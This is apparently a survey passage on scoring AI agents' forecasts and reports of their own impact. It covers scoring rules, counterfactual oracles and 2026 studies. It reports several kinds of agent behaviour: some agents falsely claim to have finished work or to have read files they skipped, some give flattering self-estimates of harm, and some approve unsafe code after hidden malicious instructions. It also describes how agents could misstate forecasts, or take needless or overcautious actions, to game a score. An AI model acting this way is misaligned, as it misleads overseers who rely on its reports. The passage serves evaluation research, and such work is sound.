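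The forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 randomly generated environments with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. For two outcomes, they construct scoring rules that make this error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. For example, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

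### Choosing what is easy to predict

Even an agent that knows the true probability p of an outcome and reports it has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. If the customer has a 50% chance of paying after a friendly reminder and a 95% chance after a threatening one, the expected score is 0.25 for the friendly reminder and about 0.05 for the threat, so an agent that optimizes only its score should send the threat.

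An agent that forecasts no impact and then does nothing gets a perfect score for its forecast if both arms share their random draws. Reporting skill instead of raw error gives an idle agent no credit, but it lets an agent raise its skill score by causing large, predictable changes. For example, an agent that cancels ten orders nobody asked it to cancel, and forecasts all ten cancellations, will beat a forecast of no impact by a wide margin.

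The correction for chance from the reminder example helps more. After the tester subtracts it, the average score in each arm is (p − f)², so a perfectly informed agent expects a score of zero from either reminder and has no reason to prefer the threat.

Even with the correction, the agent can lower its expected error by avoiding things it knows little about. Suppose again that the agent thinks order 17 has a 50% chance of being linked. The order is either linked in every rerun or in none, so the outcome doesn't vary between runs and the tester has nothing to subtract. The agent still expects an error of 0.25 if it cancels the order and none if it leaves the order alone.

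### Misstating the option nobody tries

Suppose a shopkeeper asks for two forecasts, one with a reminder and one without, and chooses whichever option gives the customer the higher chance of paying. The true chances are 50% with the reminder and 25% without it. If the agent reports these chances, the shopkeeper sends the reminder and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the agent says 20% with the reminder and 25% without, the shopkeeper doesn't send it, which halves the chance of being paid. The agent's expected score improves to 0.19, and nobody discovers that the 20% was false. Boeken and colleagues adapted these numbers from Othman and Sandholm, who described the problem in 2010.

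According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Othman and Sandholm also proved that no rule that treats all options alike can fix this if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extends the result to any decision-maker who sometimes gives an option zero probability. Two forecasters who disagree only about an option that nobody will try expect the same score for any given answer, so no scoring rule can make each of them do best by reporting its own beliefs.

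Their remedy is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the chosen option. If the shopkeeper follows the better forecast 90% of the time, the agent's score is multiplied by 1.11 on those occasions and by ten on the others. The probabilities cancel on average, so the agent's expected score is the sum of its scores for both options, whichever one it recommends. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that forecasters needn't know the probabilities as long as they trust that none is zero.

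If the shopkeeper chooses at random, they sometimes have to take the worse option. The less often this happens, the more weight each of those occasions gets, so a 1% chance of the worse option gives a weight of 100. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

In a resettable environment, the tester can run both options every time and get the exact sum, which choosing an option at random gives only on average. The table shows the agent's expected loss for the honest answer and for the false answer of 20%.

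| How the tester scores the forecasts | Honest answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option only | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Random choice, with weighted scores | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Both options, added together | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Chosen option only, corrected for chance | 0 | 0 |
| Both options, corrected for chance | 0 | 0.09 |

Correcting for chance removes the reward for lying, but it penalises the lie only if the tester runs both options, including the one that the agent misdescribed.

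An agent may also misstate a forecast because it wants a particular decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. If the forecaster predicts rain, the mayor will hire the hall instead of using the park. Suppose an agent earns one point for cancelling order 17, and the shopkeeper refuses permission if the agent puts the chance of losing a linked order at 10% or more. An agent that believes the chance is 30% can say 9%. This worsens its expected Brier score by only (0.30 − 0.09)² = 0.044, so the score would need about 23 times as much weight to make honesty worthwhile. If the agent believed the chance was 11%, the score would need 2,500 times as much weight.

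Boutilier proposes a payment that offsets the forecaster's stake in the decision. In the shopkeeper example, the agent could get its point even when the shopkeeper refuses. The offset works only if whoever sets the payment knows the stake. In a test, the tester can remove the stake by running the action regardless of the agent's forecast.

### What running both arms leaves unsolved

Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts observationally correct if it is right about every option that has some chance of being chosen, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the rest. The agent that forecast 20% and 25% was observationally correct, because the shopkeeper was certain to choose the option whose forecast was true. When a tester runs both arms, both forecasts must be right for the set to be observationally correct.

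However, checking every forecast doesn't by itself ensure that honest forecasts score best. Boeken and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about how forecasts influence the choice between options, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees even observationally correct forecasts, even if every option always has some chance of being chosen. The proof uses the fact that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. For example, saying 10% when the true chance is 5% gives an expected Brier score of 0.05, while correctly saying 50% gives 0.25, and lower scores are better. If the person deciding usually chooses the easy option only after hearing the false 10%, the agent gets a better expected score by saying it.

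They give two solutions. The first is for a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best. The forecaster's score is the value of the result plus a bonus for accuracy that is smaller than the difference in value between any two options. With payment worth 1 and a maximum bonus of 0.2, the honest agent in the reminder example expects a score of 0.65 and the dishonest one 0.41. This encourages good decisions, but it doesn't suit a test of impact, because the agent can say anything about the option it advises against as long as that option still looks worse. Its estimate of the difference between the options could therefore be far off.

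The second solution is the correction for chance. It needs at least two runs of each scored option, which may be impossible in ordinary life but is easy when the environment can be reset. Boeken and colleagues prove that a corrected score is best when the forecast is observationally correct, provided a correct forecast exists.

In the reminder example, a correct forecast always exists because the customer's chance of paying after a reminder doesn't depend on what the agent said beforehand. But when the option is "the agent acts" rather than "send this reminder", what the agent does may depend on its forecast. Suppose an agent that forecasts two cancellations remembers that the orders are linked, separates them and causes only one. If it forecasts one, it doesn't think about the link and causes two, so neither forecast can be right. An agent that tries to match its forecast causes the opposite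 problem, because almost any forecast can come true and count as correct under the corrected score. Running both arms can't solve either problem, because the forecast affects the outcome within the action arm.

### Forecasting in one copy and acting in another

If the agent makes its forecast in a separate copy of the shop, as suggested earlier, the copy of the agent that does the task never sees the number and so can't aim for it. The forecasting copy must also leave nothing behind that the acting copy can read, such as a note on an outside service that restoring the snapshot doesn't reset.

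Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a similar separation for a system that only answers questions, which they call a counterfactual oracle. They wanted to stop a very capable system from manipulating people through its answers. Usually, people read the answer after the oracle has shut down, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it.

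They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 60% of the forecast plus 70% of what it would otherwise have been. So if a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, its profit rose to 7.8 when people read the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for those that people read.

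Separate copies have the same drawback, because in normal use the agent acts with its forecast still in its memory. If the question reminds the agent to separate linked orders, it will cause two cancellations in the test but only one in normal use, so a forecast of two would be right in the test but wrong for the shopkeeper.

A tester can measure this difference by adding a third group of runs, in which the agent makes a forecast and then carries out the task in the same copy. This doubles the number of agent runs. If the average impact is 2.0 without a forecast and 1.3 with one, forecasting prevents 0.7 cancellations on average. The tester should publish the forecasting scores for both groups. If forecasts are much more accurate when the agent remembers them, forecasting may be helping the agent plan, or the agent may be making its forecasts come true. Extra changes that the task didn't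 require would point to the second explanation.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. For the same reason, a tester who discards one copy's forecast shouldn't show the acting copy a forecast from another copy.

Chan instead suggests paying human experts a fixed amount and penalising them if an audit finds a misstatement. Chan doubts that anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and the proposal assumes that audits are more likely to catch larger misstatements. Reruns in copies not exposed to the forecast could serve as the audit, with the corrected squared error as the penalty.

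### Fixing the commands first

Alternatively, the agent can write all its commands before it learns that it must forecast their effects. The tester then asks for the forecast and runs the commands exactly as written. The agent can no longer add a cancellation to match its forecast, and it had no reason to choose commands with predictable effects. "Run these commands" is also a fixed option in Boeken and colleagues' sense, so a correct forecast exists.

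However, agents normally look at the result of each command before choosing the next, and a fixed list can't adapt if a command fails. The tester can reduce this problem by replaying commands from an earlier run by the same agent and restoring that run's random draws, so that each command runs in the situation the agent chose it for.

Either way, the test becomes narrower. An agent that sees the list has to predict how the shop will respond, but it doesn't have to predict its own actions. This remedy works well when the shopkeeper approves commands one at a time and so relies mainly on the agent's knowledge of the shop, but approving a whole task in advance also requires the agent to know what it will do.

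### When the score has consequences

The simplest remedy is to score the forecasts without rewarding them. If a tester evaluates a finished model and the score never affects its training, the model gains nothing by gaming the score, and the three problems mostly don't arise. Forecasts may still influence actions, because an agent can treat "I will cancel two orders" as an instruction to itself. A model may also have learned elsewhere to aim for high scores whenever it recognises a test. It is therefore still worth using separate copies of the model to forecast and to act, which takes little extra compute because a forecast needs only one short run.

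If the agent is scored but not rewarded for its scores, nobody can use them to improve it. Once a developer trains on the scores, the agent's actions can start to change in ways that raise its forecasting score. Choosing between finished models can have the same effect, even if no model acts to raise its score. If a developer tests twenty versions and keeps the one with the smallest error, an overcautious version that leaves most tasks undone has an advantage. The developer should at least compare versions that complete the same tasks, and should look at side effects separately.

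Using separate copies to forecast and act doesn't fully solve the problem in training, because both copies are the same model. The acting copy can't see the forecast, but training can still teach the model to act predictably everywhere, which makes its forecasts more accurate. For example, a shop agent might learn never to touch an order that could be linked.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that avoid rewarding this kind of influence. The trainer holds the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, then updates the probabilities and repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to an honest fixed point, and the starting point rather than the score determines which one. For the shop's agent, the trainer could first record the outcomes of many action runs, then train the forecasts against those records without rewarding the actions for the forecasts' accuracy.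 Because the same model forecasts and acts, training one could still alter the other, so the trainer should check regularly whether the agent is completing fewer tasks or causing different side effects than before.

These problems affect reports less, because the tester asks for them only after counting the cancellations, when the agent can't change the count to suit its answer. But if the agent expects the question while it works, and its training has rewarded accurate reports, it may favour actions whose effects are easy to report accurately.

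## How well models forecast the effects of actions

No published benchmark appears to run an environment with and without an agent and score the agent's forecast against the difference. None of the studies below does this, and most check forecasts against the next state of the environment or against whether the agent completed its task. However, in reinforcement-learning work from 2023, an agent sometimes did nothing so that it could learn which changes in its environment were its own.

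If nothing changes unless the agent acts, the next state or task success can stand in for impact. In the shop, the agent also has to forecast what the nightly job would do if the agent didn't act. Most of the evidence therefore concerns Y1, the outcome when the agent acts, and often only one step ahead.

### One command, several changes

*EnvSimBench*, from May 2026, tests how well models forecast the effects of single commands in 167 small software systems, such as one that tracks borrowed equipment. The model receives the whole starting state, the command and the code that will carry it out. It then predicts the software's reply and every change to the stored data. The benchmark's builders obtained the true next state by running the code. Nothing else acts on these systems in the meantime, so the difference between the starting state and the next state is the command's immediate impact.

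The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of next states that any model predicted exactly. The test set has 100 commands for each number of changes.

| Changes the command makes | Lowest of seven models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% |
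| 7 | 6% | 24% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% |

The models were nearly always right when a command would change nothing, but their accuracy fell sharply when it changed several things. Exact matching, which counts an answer as wrong if it contains any mistake, explains only part of the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81% of single changes right. If it had predicted each of five changes independently with that accuracy, it would have got all five right 35% of the time, but it did so only 5% of the time.

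The partial recovery at seven changes also appeared in the original set of 400 commands, where it came from long but simple commands, such as blocking a week of consecutive dates in a property's calendar.

The models often missed secondary updates. When they failed on a command with at least three changes and the right answer included a newly created item, they omitted that item 68–79% of the time. In one example, returning a piece of equipment changes four fields and adds a log entry. Five models omitted the log entry. GPT-5.4 included it and got all four fields right, but failed because it guessed the entry's automatically generated key. Values that nobody could know in advance appeared in only 23–28% of the failures on such commands, so most failures have another cause. An agent could also easily miss the linked order in the shop, which is another secondary update.

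Other errors came from models applying rules that weren't in the code. One command added three wildlife sightings, and the software accepted them. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the software would reject them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models predicted that it would reject valid latitudes.

A model can also predict the software's reply correctly while wrongly predicting its state. On the original commands with five changes, GLM-5 got the reply right 90% of the time and the state right 2% of the time. An agent like this would see the success message it expected and have no reason to suspect that it was wrong about the database.

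Reasoning at length before answering raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on commands that change something from 10% to 19%, but changed the other models' accuracy by less than three percentage points. Training helped mainly with the easier commands. The builders trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 6,200 examples from other environments. On the original set, it predicted 80% of single changes, compared with 72% for the best of the seven larger models, but it got only 2% of the commands with five changes right.

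Stronger models have come out since and may do better, but an agent in a live shop would seldom have access to the complete state and the code.

### Better predictions and better agents

Developers usually train agents to predict states in the hope that the agents will act better. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a model first explores an environment while the trainers record every action and what followed. The model then practises predicting the next state, earning a reward of 1 if its description is close enough in meaning to the real one and 0 otherwise. At this stage it isn't told whether it completed any task.

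Even so, a small model's task success rose from 13.0% to 32.6% in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. Another small model's rose from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. After ordinary training on task success, the models reached 87.9% and 43.7%, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for the same training without the prediction stage.

The training target is the next state, but these results measure task success. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions were responsible for the gain. They trained copies of the same small model in ALFWorld with different rewards. One copy was rewarded for predicting the true next observation. Another was rewarded for matching an observation from an unrelated moment in the game, so its training rewarded wrong predictions. A third received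 a reward decided by a coin flip. A separate language model then judged each copy's predictions on 1,200 new actions.

| Training reward | Predictions judged correct | Tasks completed in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% |

The copy trained on unrelated observations predicted much worse than the untrained model, yet completed three times as many tasks. The copy trained on true observations had a success rate less than three percentage points higher. All three trained copies got stuck less often, spending 2–3% of their steps repeating themselves, compared with 25% for the untrained model. When the agents had to write their own commands instead of choosing from a list, the copy trained on unrelated observations completed 14.5% of tasks, compared with 9.0%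 for the copy trained on true observations.

This audit used a small model and fairly simple environments, so correct predictions may matter more elsewhere. But it shows that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at forecasting, so task success is a poor substitute for checking forecasts directly. Training on true targets did improve the forecasts. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, it raised the share of correct predictions from 36.7% to 71.7%.

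### Forecasts of the agent's own results

An approver usually wants to know how a whole piece of work will turn out. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an agent write and repeatedly improve a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA. In each round, before changing the code, the agent had to write down a range for the new version's score. In the next round, it had to compare that range with the actual score.

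The agent's forecasts are compared with the measured score of its own program, which is close to a measure of impact. The score would have stayed about the same if the agent had left the code alone, so a forecast of the new score is also a forecast of the improvement. In one of Smith's examples, the agent expected a change to raise the score for one protein by 0.01 to 0.02, but the score fell by 0.03. Only 17 of about 64 versions in the main search beat the best so far, so an agent that expected every change to help would usually have been wrong.

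Writing forecasts didn't make the agent better at research. Smith tested ten versions of the procedure with different parts removed or changed. Seven did no better than repeatedly asking the same model for a new program and keeping the best one. The full procedure, which included written forecasts, did worse than this baseline and used seven to eight times as much text.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to make a simpler forecast. At every step of a task, the agent stated the probability that its current attempt would eventually succeed, and training rewarded it using a Brier score computed against whether the attempt did succeed. The household tasks in ALFWorld don't get completed unless the agent acts, so the probability of success is also the agent's average effect on completion. It doesn't cover any other changes the agent makes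 along the way.

Before training, the agent was far too confident, giving an average chance of success of 48% when only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Training with four versions of the reward lowered its average confidence to between 8% and 16%, and shrank the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, since an agent that always said 6% would have had almost no gap.

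Hathidara therefore also measured how often a step from a successful attempt had a higher stated confidence than a step from a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. Over the first three steps of each attempt, the score rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Long attempts tend to fail, so including later steps would have been misleading. Over all steps, a rule that only counted steps scored higher than the agent's confidence.

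Most of the gain in ALFWorld came from recognising hard tasks sooner. Before training, when the agent was set to give its most likely answer, its forecast at the first step was 50% for every task in a sample of 64. Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and found that training did not clearly improve the agent's ability to tell them apart. Training did improve this ability in the opening steps of another text game, TextWorld. Such forecasts could help somebody decide which tasks to give an agent, but they are less useful for deciding whether to interrupt an attempt that is going wrong.

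### Imagining the outcome first

Some agents choose between actions by imagining what each would lead to and taking the one with the best imagined result. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, compared imagined outcomes with real ones at 1,590 decision points in ALFWorld. For each decision, they replayed the game up to that point, carried out each of four possible actions, and used the next observation as the true outcome. A planning program, given the location of every object, also worked out which action was best.

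The table shows how often three models chose the best action, depending on what they read beside each one.

| Note beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Outcome imagined by the same model | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Real outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Real outcomes helped all three models, so they were able to use the notes. Their own imagined outcomes made no difference.

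One of the four actions at each decision was impossible, such as taking an object from a cupboard the agent had already left. The game responds to these actions with "Nothing happens," so they are a small test of whether a model can predict that its impact will be zero. Llama predicted that 86% of the impossible actions would work, Qwen 25% and Gemma 27%. When the two larger models correctly predicted failure, they had mostly ranked the action last already, so the prediction added little information. All three models were poor at predicting which objects an action would reveal, with an F1 of 0.16 to 0.18.

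Over whole games, imagined outcomes did help. Qwen completed 81.3% of 134 new games without them and 90.3% with them, about the same as with real outcomes (88.8%). Yet the imagined outcomes were mostly wrong. When Qwen imagined that the object it needed was in a place it hadn't visited, and went there, it found the object 32% of the time. Without imagined outcomes, it found the object on 16% of its first visits to a place.

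The notes seem to have helped mainly by reminding the agent of what it had seen. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised success to 87.3%. Swapping the imagined outcomes between actions lowered success to 76.1%, so each note had to be about the right action to help. Asking an agent for a forecast can therefore improve its behaviour even if the forecast is wrong, which is another reason for a tester to ask in a separate copy.

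Predictive guardrails use forecasts of an action's consequences to stop an agent before it does harm. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for them, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on them. This part of the study gave agents one score for following safety rules and another for completing tasks. In office workflows, the gate improved the safety scores of all four agents tested, but in household tasks the results were mixed.

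The experimenters then changed what the gate told one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, in the office workflows.

| Predictions given to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Available on request | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Gate with normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Gate with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Gate with inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Gate with results from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

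Irrelevant text led to a better safety score than real predictions, and inverted predictions led to the best score. A better safety score doesn't show that the forecasts were correct, because an agent that gets very little done also breaks few rules. In the last row, the experimenters replaced each forecast with the result of trying the action in a separate sandbox. This did no better than the ordinary predictions, because an action that passes the check can still come before one that breaks a rule.

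Zhao and colleagues also checked the models' predictions against recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether the current action or, in the office workflows, an action up to five steps later would break a rule. Several models found far fewer of the later violations, although their overall accuracy held up because most actions were safe. Predicting a later violation also requires guessing what the agent will do before then, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the environment. The labels come only from the recorded runs, with no comparison runs to show what would have happened if the agent had held back.

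### Predicting what an edit will change

In August 2026, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme published *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which compares two arms, although they differ only in the prompt. It describes CHIVE, a system that searches a model's answers for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. CHIVE collects 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to each edited one. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

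These results provide questions with known answers. A predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then judges whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. With 30 answers in each arm, the standard error is at most 13 points, so chance should rarely turn an edit with no effect into a "yes". The rule also makes the test easier by leaving out edits with effects between 15 and 50 points. The test doesn't measure whether the predictor knows how large an effect is.

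Claude Opus 4.8 did not make these predictions any better when given any of three tools for reading the other model's internal activity. Training helped more than the tools did. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to predict how edits would affect their own answers. Both improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from a different source. They also improved on a kind of question absent from the training, in which the prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the model had to say whether removing it would change its answer. On the new cases, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

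A tester could build similar training data for impact by running both arms in many copies of a shop and asking an agent to predict the difference. The results with CHIVE suggest that this could work, but the models learned what changes their own answers rather than what happens to orders. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple ones such as coding mistakes, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

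### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

To forecast its impact over a whole task, an agent has to predict its own actions as well as the shop's response. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models predict their own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models had learned from the data and showed no sign of special access to their own workings. Earlier studies using hints had given mixed results.

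Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a similar conclusion for ordinary models. Across nine kinds of evaluation and twelve model set-ups, they measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, exploiting a flaw in a test or breaking a company's policy. They scored predictions against the model's own measured behaviour, with no second arm for comparison. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour across situations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

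| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answer about itself was no better than its answer about AI agents in general. Larger models predicted AI behaviour better, but showed no special advantage in predicting their own. Similarity between models can't explain this, because self-predictions were also weak in customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, where each model behaved very distinctively. But in those tasks the models saw only the opening situation and had to predict a long conversation, which would be hard for anyone.

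The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On average, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, but it did. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

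To check whether an agent's self-knowledge improves its forecast of its own impact, a tester can give a different model the same information and ask for the same forecast, then ask the agent what a capable agent in general would cause. This takes little extra work, because the same reruns can score all three forecasts. If the agent's own forecast is no more accurate than the other two, a shopkeeper would do better to rely on one of those, because a model is less likely to understate harm when the forecast isn't about itself.

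## How well agents and people report the difference they made

Unlike a forecast, a report describes something that has already happened, but the agent still has to infer what would have happened if it had not acted. The agent may also have a reason to make its work look good, because people judge the work partly by the report and because its training may have rewarded reports that sounded successful.

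### Overlooked, left out or wrongly claimed

In the shop, nine orders are newly cancelled in the morning, and the nightly job would have cancelled seven of them anyway. The agent's report can go wrong in three ways. The agent may overlook the linked order and report one cancellation. It may notice that the linked order was cancelled but not report it. Or it may take credit for all nine.

A tester can find a change missing from the agent's report by comparing the report with the database and the agent's log. The log also helps show whether the agent overlooked the change or knew about it and left it out. If the linked order's new status never appeared in anything the agent read, the agent probably didn't know about it. If it did appear, the tester can copy the conversation, take away the agent's tools and ask whether any other order changed. A correct answer shows that the agent had the information,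 although the question may have made it check its record more carefully.

Only the false claim of credit requires a no-action run to detect. A report that nine more orders are now cancelled matches the database. The log shows one cancel command, but it doesn't show which of the other eight orders would have been cancelled anyway.

It helps to ask the agent for both outcomes as well as the difference:

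| What the agent gets wrong | New cancellations, according to the agent | Without the agent, according to the agent | Reported impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Overlooks or leaves out the linked order | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Takes credit for the nightly job's work | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Attributes the linked order to the nightly job | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Two of these agents report an impact of one, the first because it doesn't mention that the linked order is cancelled, and the second because it attributes the cancellation to the nightly job.

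### Claims that the work is finished

Several studies from 2026 compare agents' reports with logs or the state of the environment. They provide evidence about what agents overlook or leave out. None includes a run without the agent, so they don't provide evidence about whether agents claim credit for results that would have happened anyway.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by models from eight families, of which 1,730 failed. The agents' closing messages claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs, 47% of the failed shop runs and 3% of the failed telecom runs. The simulated customer can check the result in telecom tasks, which may discourage false claims, but telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways. In AppWorld, where agents record a status when they finish, 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs had the status "success".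 These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the figure leaves out runs where the agent recorded no status.

Having another model read the run is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tried five models as judges of the τ²-bench runs, with several prompts. None scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to rate the run a success, whether or not it was one.

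A failed task doesn't show whether the agent knew it had failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' claims about which files they had read, which the agents could check in their own records. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files for a job fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

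Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Opus 5 left files unread, it always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a complete review. Grok-4.6 didn't mention the gap in 66% of its incomplete reviews and made a false claim in 10%.

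Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read at least part of every file. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had seen all the lines needed to identify them, and only 2% otherwise. They therefore probably missed most defects because they hadn't seen the necessary lines, but the false claims of complete reviews contradicted the agents' own records.

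In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This led to more complete reviews, but 83–100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model. Simpler jobs did not reliably produce false claims, so the researchers used jobs that required unusually thorough reading, and these rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The misleading reviews were also about files the agent hadn't read, rather than changes it had made.

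Agents may have evidence in their records but not use it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, gave three small models tasks they couldn't complete as asked, for example because a required file was unavailable. A detector monitored each model's internal activity for signs of a misleading report. When it found them, the software prompted the agent to check its record, correct any unsupported claims and disclose failures. This reduced misleading reports by 40.6% on average. The agents could therefore use the evidence when prompted, but because the prompt also asked for disclosure, the reduction doesn't show whether they had overlooked the evidence or chosen not to mention it.

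### Reports made during the work

A supervisor who wants to stop a task halfway needs to know what the agent has already changed. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents label their progress in every message to the customer in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. There were four labels: gathering information, ready to act, something changed but task unfinished, and task complete. The researchers determined the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh environment and reading its state.

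Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of tasks usually left out the label. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually included it, and were right at least 90% of the time before anything had changed and about 88% of the time after the task was complete. In between, they were right only 6–12% of the time. For the five models that did worst at this middle stage, 82–90% of the wrong labels there were ones that belong before any change, so these agents were in effect reporting that nothing had changed when something had.

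GPT-6 Astra made a different mistake, often labelling completed tasks as unfinished. After the experimenters removed some formatting that hid its labels, it was right every time in the middle of a task but recognised only 48% of completed tasks as complete. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 also did worse at the end than in the middle, and all their wrong labels at the end named an earlier stage. These errors understate what the agent achieved, so a wish to look successful can't explain them. Some may come from the label itself, since an agent that has transferred a customer to a person may not count the problem as solved.

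Agents' reports can also change when the state of the task doesn't. In separate scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the tool needed for the last step and assigned that step to another system. False claims that the task was complete rose from 6% to 64%, although the last step was still not done. The agents may have meant that their own part was finished, so a tester should state whether a question is about the agent's work or the whole task.

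### The same action, rated as the agent's own

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for correctness or risk. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as something they had just done than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software problems and rated them, and the software's tests showed which fixes worked. When a model rated fixes in a new conversation, it would rate a working fix higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated a fix from its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same turn. The ratings of faulty fixes rose most. In another experiment, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code that they had written after following malicious instructions hidden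 in the project.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference to the bias. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and was usually strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Giving one of the models more time to reason had no consistent effect.

These were ratings of quality and risk in short exchanges, not estimates of impact, but they suggest a precaution. A tester can give the log and final database to a new copy of the model and ask for a second report. If the second report includes the linked order and the agent's own report doesn't, the log and database contained enough information to find it.

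### Credit for what would have happened anyway

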